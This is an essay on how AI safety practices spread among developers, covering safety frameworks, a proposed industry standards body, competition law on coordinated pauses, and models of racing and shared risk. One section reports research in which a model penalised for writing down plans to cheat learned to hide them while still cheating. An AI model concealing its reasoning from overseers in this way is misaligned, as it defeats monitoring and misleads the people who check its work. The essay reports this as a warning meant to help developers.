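
Published accounts of safety practice tend to leave out the tedious details, but people take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", had earlier worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Someone who has worked at both companies knows which checks each one actually runs, though confidentiality agreements limit what they may repeat. Recruits can also influence companies they never join, as Amodei found when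 new staff told other firms why they had turned them down.

Customers can also spread safety practices. A bank that buys an AI model can use the contract to require the supplier to report security incidents, and the supplier may find it simplest to offer everyone the same terms. This works best for harms that the customer would suffer. A bank has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers make a pathogen, so customers probably do least about the most serious risks.

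Public comparison puts pressure on developers that lag behind on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, regularly publishes an index that grades the leading developers on safety, but graders can reward only what they can see, which is mostly documents. Industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum turn one member's method into guidance for all. Legislators can then make a practice compulsory. They often start from what the leading developers already do, because it is hard to argue that a rule is impossible to follow when three companies already follow it.

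It is hard to tell afterwards which of these routes mattered. If two companies adopt the same practice in the same month, one may have copied the other, or both may have been responding to the same government.

### Safety frameworks since 2023

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case of a safety practice spreading between developers. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. It ranked models by danger, much as biologists rank laboratories by the germs they handle, and listed the safeguards each level required. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three documents had the same basic parts: a list of dangerous skills, the level of each skill that triggers action, tests to detect that level, and matching safeguards.

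The next companies to publish frameworks had a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed. The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in the last weeks before Paris. The public deadline seems to have prompted them to act, when Anthropic's example alone had not done so in over a year.

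Few Chinese developers signed the Seoul list, although the organisers had approached them. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed their own list, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Zhipu had signed both, so the two lists together covered 32 companies. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Even if all thirteen had signed one of the lists, that is only 41% of the signatories.

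The number of frameworks has since become a poorer measure of voluntary adoption, because some developers no longer have a choice. Since January 2026, California has required developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework. New York's governor signed a similar act in December 2025. The European Union has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025, and those that follow its code of practice must write a framework.

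### What spread in substance

More companies have adopted the format than the commitment to stop. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the Seoul and Chinese texts and found similar, sometimes identical, language. Both sets of signers promised to red-team their models, disclose what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal safety teams. The Chinese text covers data and infrastructure protection in more detail and includes a specific line on open-source projects. It lacks Seoul's central element, the red lines that a company promises not to cross. Singer suggests that Beijing was counting on AI for economic growth and may have found red lines too restrictive.

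The Chinese pledge may still carry more weight than a Western reader would expect, because voluntary pledges in China can lead to regulation. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry led the effort, and Singer notes that the alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations became the basis for Chinese rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms.

Red lines matter because they are the part of a framework most likely to make a company lose its lead. Western companies have not held to them firmly either. In February 2026, Anthropic, which started the practice, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival does, and these clauses have also spread from one framework to another, so exceptions to good practice can spread in the same ways as the practice itself.

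California's law does not fix this, because it requires a developer to follow its own framework but lets the developer set the thresholds. A company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less, which gives its lawyers a reason to make the next version vaguer. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic would take in within seven minutes at its reported annualized revenue of $81 billion.

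Even so, the spread of safety frameworks has done some good. METR could tell the public that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold only because Anthropic had written one down. If a company has no framework, an outside reviewer would first have to persuade the company that any threshold existed.

### Which practices are safe to share

A developer that wants others to copy its safety work has to consider what else they might learn from it. This risk varies a good deal between practices.

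| Practice | How widely to share it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, background checks on staff, and rules that stop one employee from altering or releasing a model alone | Publish | They reveal almost nothing about how to build a stronger model |
| Red teaming and outside audits | Publish the procedure and hold back working attacks | Every developer needs the method, but criminals could use the results |
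| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Share within a small group | A test can alert rivals to a skill that is both dangerous and profitable |
| Alignment techniques, which make a model pursue the goals its developer intends | Decide case by case | A model that follows instructions better is also a better product |
| Computer security | Publish general rules and share exact configurations privately | Thieves can study a detailed description of a defence |
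| Incident reports | Publish the lesson and limit the details | Details can show what an unreleased model can do, and can invite lawsuits |

Alignment is the area of safety where it is hardest to decide whether to share research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model on their ratings. Safety researchers did much of the early work on this technique, which then helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT and so probably sped up the race between AI developers. A researcher who had foreseen this in 2017 would have faced a dilemma about whether to publish.

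Sharing also has less obvious drawbacks. If every developer runs the same tests, they will all miss the same dangers. Companies may also cut their own safety research and wait for a rival's. Neither drawback is much of a reason to withhold a policy on background checks. The entries in the table are judgements, though, and I doubt anyone could say how much a competitor gains from seeing, for instance, a good test for bioweapons skills.

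### A published warning about training penalties

In March 2025 OpenAI researchers published a warning that other developers can learn from. During training, developers reward a model for good results and penalise it for bad ones. In experiments, the researchers deliberately penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a task.

The model learned to hide its plans and went on cheating, so an engineer who read only its written reasoning would have thought its behavior had improved. The model probably learned to take shortcuts without writing about them because it lost reward whenever it mentioned one. The researchers advised developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

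A competitor can act on that advice within days by checking whether its own scoring software ever has access to the model's reasoning. It can also compare what its models do with what they write, so that it does not assume a model behaves better just because it has stopped writing about bad behavior.

The warning probably gave OpenAI's rivals little help in building a stronger model, which makes it close to ideal to publish. It is harder to know how many of them changed their training because of it, since a company that fixes the same fault has little reason to announce it.

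### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Companies that learn from each other's papers can still choose what to ignore. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation that would leave them less choice. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers fund and which polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency.

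Kahn (2026), in *Demis Hassabis's proposal for a FINRA for AI gains momentum*, describes a FINRA-style body that AI companies would fund, but whose board would include independent experts and representatives of the open-source community. The body would define which models count as frontier models and test them, working with government laboratories on national security. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, they could become mandatory for any model distributed in the United States. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

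If developers agreed to a shared 30-day wait, a member that spent an extra month on testing would not fall behind other members, but a company outside the scheme would still gain a month on all of them.

The proposal had wide support at first. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. But according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei and Altman wanted different things. Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block a release from the first day, while Altman wanted an American-led international forum similar to the UN's nuclear agency.

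The White House considered a version of the plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. It went no further than a draft executive order. The effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to the Chinese financial journalist 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry first. Representatives of the three companies had been meeting as a working group since July, according to 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026).

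In late September The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. 李 gives its planned functions:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
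- certifying independent auditors.

The last of these, certifying auditors, could turn out to be the most powerful. At present METR can criticise Anthropic and keep its reputation whatever Anthropic thinks. If customers and governments came to accept only certified auditors, the companies' own organisation would decide who may audit the companies. The working group has considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, though it had not yet contacted some of the people on its lists. Appointing her would bring in expertise, but it would also give an auditor's chief executive a role in the body that certifies auditors.

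The group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members think it has too few resources. The group had also not decided who would be members. 李 reports that it did not expect to include Meta and many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set that threshold.

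The companies had also not explained what would happen to a member that broke the rules, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The comparison with FINRA is weakest on this point. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and a federal agency can overrule it. SAFA would copy FINRA's funding model without any of these powers or checks.

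Hassabis had hoped to launch by the end of 2026, and the companies later aimed for the end of that year or early 2027. By early December they had not announced a launch or a list of members.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, days after the news about SAFA, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. Mascellino describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have independent board members oversee all of this. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

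Meta and Nvidia, whose chiefs had resisted the earlier plan, joined the accord, perhaps because its requirements are weaker. It contains no thresholds and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord and SAFA could complement each other, since companies that have promised to hire outside auditors will need a way to tell good auditors from deferential ones.

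The Seoul commitments were easier to check than the accord. Signers had until February 2025 to publish what level of risk they would not accept, so anyone could see who had missed the deadline. Under the accord, a company could satisfy all four layers on paper by hiring an undemanding auditor.

### Who writes the rules

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned who would draft the rules and who would benefit from them.

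The fear is reasonable because the cost of meeting a standard is largely fixed. A hypothetical $5 million a year for required tests and audits would be about 0.006% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million a year. Established companies could therefore shut out newcomers even if they wrote the rules in good faith.

Developers of open models also worry about standards they can't meet. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run and alter it. They can't withdraw the model afterwards or watch how people use it. A standard that required either would rule out open models altogether and benefit companies that sell access to closed ones. But the danger may also be real, since a user who has the weights can remove the safeguards. If the people who write a rule profit from it, their evidence should be examined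 closely, but the rule may still be right.

There is a good case for letting the industry take part, because the companies employ many of the people who understand the models and can pay for the computing power that large-scale testing needs. They can also revise a test in weeks, while a legislature may need years. The American nuclear industry shows that self-regulation can be strict. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators founded an institute that sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one. The operators had a strong motive, because another accident anywhere would have turned the public against them all. Their self-regulation was also backed by a government regulator that could shut a plant down. AI companies share the motive, but SAFA as planned would not have a regulator with that power behind it.

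FINRA's record is less encouraging. Kahn notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of serving the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. A safety body that depends on three companies for its budget would find it even harder to offend one of them.

Earlier in the summer, company leaders had made a similar offer of shared standards to the G7 governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting it on condition that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards are enforceable. The September plan for SAFA met neither condition. Hassabis's original proposal came closer because it included outsiders on the board and a path to mandatory tests. The three founders could partly answer the charge that they are forming a cartel by starting with the rules that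 burden them most, such as the 30-day review, and by setting the threshold high enough that a small company meets it only when its model is as dangerous as theirs.

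## What competition law allows

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to release any model until outsiders had tested it for 30 days, three competitors would be agreeing on when to sell their products. An American court might find that illegal even if the wait made everyone safer.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Competition law assumes that customers do better when companies decide separately what to sell, when and at what price. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Read literally, this would ban most business contracts, so courts ban only unreasonable restraints. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are generally illegal per se, meaning that proof of the agreement is enough, however good the reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements under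 the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Both tests require an agreement. A developer that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate section 1, and neither does a rival that notices the delay and does the same, as long as the two have no understanding between them.

Safety is hard to use as a defence, even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI developers can still argue that working together gives customers a better product, but they can't easily argue that competition makes AI dangerous, which is the main reason for slowing down together.

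The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all enforce the law, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and an illegal delay makes a year's service worth 5% less to them. Together they lose $240 million, so the companies owe them $720 million.

### Five measures, from least to most exposed

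In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the lawyer Nicholas Felstead concluded that developers were unlikely to raise serious competition concerns by testing each other's models, sharing incident reports or building test models together. He found an agreed pause much harder to defend. The table applies that reasoning to five measures and adds some precautions that competition lawyers commonly recommend.

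| Measure | What creates the risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing attack data | A warning may include business facts, such as a customer's name or a launch date | Send only technical details, through a third party that removes the rest |
| Joint tests of released models | Staff who meet to compare results may also discuss prices or plans | Agree on an agenda, have a lawyer attend and publish the results |
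| Exchanging unreleased research | Each company learns what the other will sell, and roughly when | Use an outside auditor, or a separate team with no say over products |
| Common release conditions | The rule may shut out newcomers or delay everyone's products | Let outsiders help write it, tie it to measured danger and let each company choose its release date |
| Agreeing to delay development | Limiting output is the whole point of the agreement | Rely on separate decisions or a legal requirement |

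Felstead notes that a competitor may work out sensitive information from an unreleased model itself, so companies that exchange such models need to do more than remove prices and dates from the paperwork. Joint safety research can also become a way to avoid competing on safety. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. AI developers could avoid this problem by leaving every participant free to adopt a new safeguard before the others do.

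Common release conditions can be abused in a different way, to keep competitors' products out of a market. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own supporters, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. A plastics company sued and won. Courts still usually judge standards under the rule of reason, and a federal statute guarantees that treatment to standards bodies that are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. The guarantee does not extend to the companies that take part, so the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would not automatically shield its founders.

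For an agreed delay, the legal risk depends on who makes the decision. Felstead considers four versions of coordinated pausing, a scheme in which one model's failed safety test leads several developers to stop work:

- If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause together, a court may well treat it as an illegal limit on output.
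- If each company contracts separately with the same auditor and promises to pause when any company's model fails, the risk remains, because one firm's failure stops another firm's work.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate competition law.

Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason to the third version. The argument relies on a comparison with sports leagues, whose teams can't offer a competition without agreeing on rules. The comparison is weak, because AI companies already sell models without any such agreement. Even if the court accepted it, the companies would still face the problem that made the engineers lose their case.

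OpenAI's charter could conflict with competition law. In it, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AI able to outperform people at most valuable work. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the other company's consent to assist it, and Felstead warns that a court might see the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

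### The 2000 guidelines and their withdrawal

For more than twenty years, companies could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the FTC and the Department of Justice issued in 2000, to see how the agencies would analyse joint projects. The agencies could apply the rule of reason to an agreement that looked illegal per se if it was reasonably necessary to a genuine joint effort that brought benefits such as lower costs or better products.

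They also set out "safety zones", where the agencies would normally leave a project alone. One covered collaborators with no more than 20% of the market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. A joint project by OpenAI and Anthropic might have met the second test, with Google, Meta and SpaceX as the other three. If Google had joined, only two of the leading American developers would have remained outside. Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped frontier developers much.

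The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to the law firm Cadwalader, they said the text no longer reflected court decisions since 2000 and relied on outdated methods of analysis. Mondaq reports that they offered no replacement and told businesses to consult the statutes and case law. The agencies had already withdrawn healthcare policy statements that included safety zones for some information sharing, according to DLA Piper (2026).

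Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In early 2026 the FTC and the Department of Justice asked for public comments on new guidance, with a deadline of 24 April. Ferguson said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". In July the agencies were still working on the guidance, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November antitrust experts were still calling for guidance on AI safety.

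### Felstead's proposals and the bill in Congress

Felstead suggests reviving the guidelines with an explicit safe harbour for AI safety research, meaning a category of conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge. A shorter policy statement could give similar assurance, as one did in 2014 for sharing cybersecurity warnings. Private plaintiffs could still sue under either approach, and a new administration could withdraw the guidelines or the statement.

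Companies can already ask the Department of Justice for a business review of a specific plan. The department may answer that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable answer does not prevent a later case. Just Security, a law and policy journal, objects that these reviews often take months. That is too slow for an urgent warning about a jailbreak, but a company could reasonably wait that long for advice on a testing agreement it expects to use for years.

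Felstead also proposes that Congress make two changes. The first would extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint research. Companies that notify the government are also liable for actual damages rather than triple damages. In the subscriber example, they would owe $240 million instead of $720 million. Many joint safety tests probably qualify already, but agreed pauses do not because the act excludes restrictions on output. Felstead would therefore add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review.

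The other change would copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking competition law. Congress has struggled to renew even that act long term, partly because some members object to the federal cybersecurity agency, as ArcaMax reported.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, takes this second approach. It would let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. As described, it would mostly protect the measures that already face the least legal risk, and it would not authorise a slowdown.

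The bill's progress is hard to follow. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a page in a science legislation tracker, lists nine co-sponsors from both parties for the House version, but no action since its introduction in July. In September an unnamed source told reporters that the Senate bill was now part of the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. Exemptions were still being debated in mid-November.

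### Is the law a real barrier?

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, and cited the airline industry as a precedent. Amodei had written three days earlier that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. The two positions may be compatible, since comparing test methods carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on a pace of development.

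On 18 September four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It doesn't claim that the safety concerns are fake. To win, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies reached an understanding, not just that their leaders held similar opinions.

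The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. The complaint cites Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, which gives executives a reason not to ask in public what the law allows. Damages of $720 million would equal about three days of Anthropic's revenue, so the company's lawyers might worry more about a long case that exposed internal safety discussions.

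There is less direct evidence that the law has prevented useful work. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may have limited their 2025 tests to released models because they feared regulators, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain the choice just as well. Just Security cites the weak joint response to distillation as an example of the effect of antitrust fears, but three of the companies were reportedly sharing information about distillation by April 2026. The Frontier Model Forum spent a year preparing its information-sharing agreement, which is stronger evidence because legal caution probably slowed that project, though it didn't stop it.

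Several critics doubt the companies' motives. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Ferguson's personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. He thought the combination would protect them from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. In October the Trump administration described it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

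Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One warned that the agencies should not weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, because the engineers' case may forbid it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

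Guidance would probably help most with exchanges of unreleased research and with common release conditions. Careful design can make such plans lawful, but a cautious lawyer may still say no. Companies that would rather not share would also lose an excuse. Guidance would help less with an agreed slowdown, because the companies' lawyers already understand the legal danger. Clearer guidelines would not make a slowdown legal, but a statute could.

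### A comparison with EU law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly separates agreements that restrict competition "by object", which are harmful by their nature, from those that restrict it by their effects. Unlike the American per se rule, it lets companies defend either kind. They must show that the agreement brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. An agreement to limit output will rarely meet these conditions.

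The EU also still has a written safe harbour for joint research, Regulation 2023/1066. It generally covers competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, a threshold the largest AI developers might well exceed, and it excludes most agreements to limit output.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. An agreement among AI developers on a minimum safety standard would be easier to defend than one on a maximum, provided that every developer remained free to exceed the minimum.

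The EU's competition chief has argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Developers that sell in Europe have to obey both US and EU competition law, so an exemption from Congress would not stop the European Commission from acting against a joint slowdown.

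## How much one safety action is worth when others act too

Under competition law, a developer can delay its own model, strengthen its own safeguards or publish what it has learned. To choose among these, it has to estimate how much each would change the total risk from all developers, including through any change in what its rivals do.

### Adding up the risks

Suppose that developer i has a probability r_i of causing a serious accident in the next year, and that the accidents are independent. The chance that nobody has an accident is the product of the developers' separate chances of avoiding one. The chance of at least one accident is therefore

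R = 1 − ∏(1 − r_i)

where ∏ stands for the product over all developers.

In an invented example, a careful developer has a risk of 2% and its rival has a risk of 10%, so the total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%. If the careful developer used a month of engineers' time to halve its own risk to 1%, the total would fall to 10.9%, a reduction of 0.9 percentage points. It could instead use the month to write up one of its existing practices and help the rival adopt it. If that cut the rival's risk to 8%, the total would fall to 9.84%, a reduction of 1.96 points.

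The rival may ignore the offer. If it adopts the practice with probability p, sharing saves 1.96p points on average, which is more than 0.9 when p is above about 46%. So the careful developer should share the practice even if the rival is slightly more likely to ignore it than to use it.

That answer is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Points saved by halving one's own risk | Points saved if all rivals adopt | Adoption chance above which sharing wins |
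|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.96 | 46% |
| The practice cuts the rival's risk only to 9% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 92% |
| Both developers start at 10% | 4.50 | 1.80 | Sharing never wins |
| There are four rivals at 10% each | 0.66 | 5.91 | 11% for each rival |

A developer that is as dangerous as its rival should fix its own problems first. A careful developer with several careless rivals should usually share its safety work, because one write-up can help all of them.

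### Four effects of one action

The example leaves out most of what a rival might do. A fuller estimate of the value of one more safety action has four parts. The table shows invented values for each part, as before, for a developer that halves its own risk by delaying a release for more testing.

| Part | Meaning | How to estimate it | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reduction | The fall in total risk if rivals change nothing | Compare failures in tests with and without the safeguard, and ask outside experts about accidents too rare to test | 0.90 |
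| Adoption effect | The fall in total risk because rivals copy the action | Count how many rivals copied similar practices, and subtract those that would have acted anyway | 0.59 |
| Competitive response | The change in total risk because rivals speed up or slow down | Compare rivals' release dates and testing times before and after earlier delays | −0.50 |
| Lost ground | The risk added when customers, staff or research move to a less careful rival | Track how many leave during a delay, and multiply by the difference in risk | −0.30 |

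Here the rival has a 30% chance of copying the extra tests, which would cut its risk by 2 points. It also speeds up, which adds 0.5 points, and wins customers, which adds 0.3. Its expected risk rises from 10% to 10.2%. Total risk falls to about 11.1%, so the delay lowers it by about 0.7 points instead of 0.9. If nobody copied the tests and the rival's risk rose by more than 0.91 points, the delay would raise total risk slightly.

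Past adoption gives a rough starting point for the second row. By October 2025, at most 41% of the companies that signed the two 2024 safety pledges had published a safety framework, though many of the signatories had promised to. A practice that nobody has promised to adopt may well spread more slowly. Only adoption that the action causes should count. If a rival has a 30% chance of adding a safeguard anyway and a 50% chance after seeing a competitor's write-up, the write-up adds 20 percentage points.

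When a developer loses customers to a rival, the effect on total risk depends on how careful the rival is by comparison. If the two are equally careful, total risk hardly changes. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly finds that government subsidies for a safety-conscious developer do not reliably make a race safer unless that developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors.

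### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Developers' choices can combine in ways other than through independent accidents. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) distinguishes three rules for how contributions determine the amount of a public good, which benefits everybody whether or not they helped to provide it. The amount may be the sum of everyone's contributions, the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these rules with a city's defences. The city may have one wall whose strength depends on all the builders' work, a wall that is only as good as its lowest point, or several walls of which only the highest matters.

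Independent accidents roughly follow the sum rule. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assigns each AI laboratory a hazard, adds the hazards to get a total H, and calculates the chance of catastrophe as 1 − e^−H. Risks of 2% and 10% correspond to hazards of 0.0202 and 0.1054, which add up to 0.1256 and again give a total risk of 11.8%. A given reduction in hazard lowers H by the same amount whichever laboratory makes it, so effort is best directed to wherever it reduces hazard the most.

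Misuse is closer to the weakest-link rule if people can switch models. Suppose 100 criminals want help from a model, and two equally capable ones are on sale. The safeguards fail 5% of the time on one and 30% on the other. Sixty of the criminals pick whichever model is easier to abuse, and 20 stay with each model out of habit. On average, 25 of the 100 succeed. The careful developer would stop fewer than one more of them by cutting its own failure rate from 5% to 1%, but 16 more by helping its rival get from 30% to 10%.

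This changes if the careful developer's model is much more capable, because criminals will then have a reason to attack its stronger safeguards. Adding developers also makes the weakest link weaker, because it raises the chance that at least one of them is careless.

Published safety research often follows the best-shot rule. If one company has published a method that catches 90% of a model's attempts to deceive its users, a second method that catches 85% of the same attempts adds almost nothing, while one that catches 95% helps everybody. A developer deciding what to research should therefore look for a problem that others have neglected, or one where it can clearly beat the best existing method. The rule doesn't fit perfectly, because research also accumulates and two mediocre methods may catch different attempts.

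The rule also affects how much each party contributes. Hirshleifer found that people provide too little of a public good under the sum rule, and that the shortfall is considerably smaller under the weakest-link rule and larger under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that laboratory experiments in which people chose in turn strongly confirmed this ordering. Under the weakest-link rule, a company can't free-ride by doing less than the others, because the lowest contribution sets the result for everyone, but under the best-shot rule it can easily wait for someone else's breakthrough.

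Weakest-link problems are still hard when the parties care to different degrees. In Varian's model, each party matches the other's effort only up to the level it would want for itself, so the party that gains least from safety relative to its costs sets the limit for everyone. If that party is an AI developer that sees little danger in misuse, a good example from its competitors won't be enough. They would have to make the safeguard easier for it to adopt, for instance by giving it a filter it can install in a day.

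### *Racing to the Precipice*

The competitive response is the hardest of the four effects to observe, so researchers have mostly studied it with mathematical models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the best-known model, in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random from 0 to a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

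A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care which team wins safely, and at e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety the teams would choose under three conditions. In each case the safety level can't exceed 1.

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses s = μ/(en).
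- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team.

With public information, the leader takes as many precautions as it can without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, so the leader's safety level is 0.6. The second team could draw level only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it gains nothing by undercutting. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader's safety level would be 0.2.

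These choices give the following probabilities of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and μ | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, disaster becomes more likely as the teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. In the bottom row, where enmity and μ are both low, public information is safer than private information, though total ignorance is still the safest.

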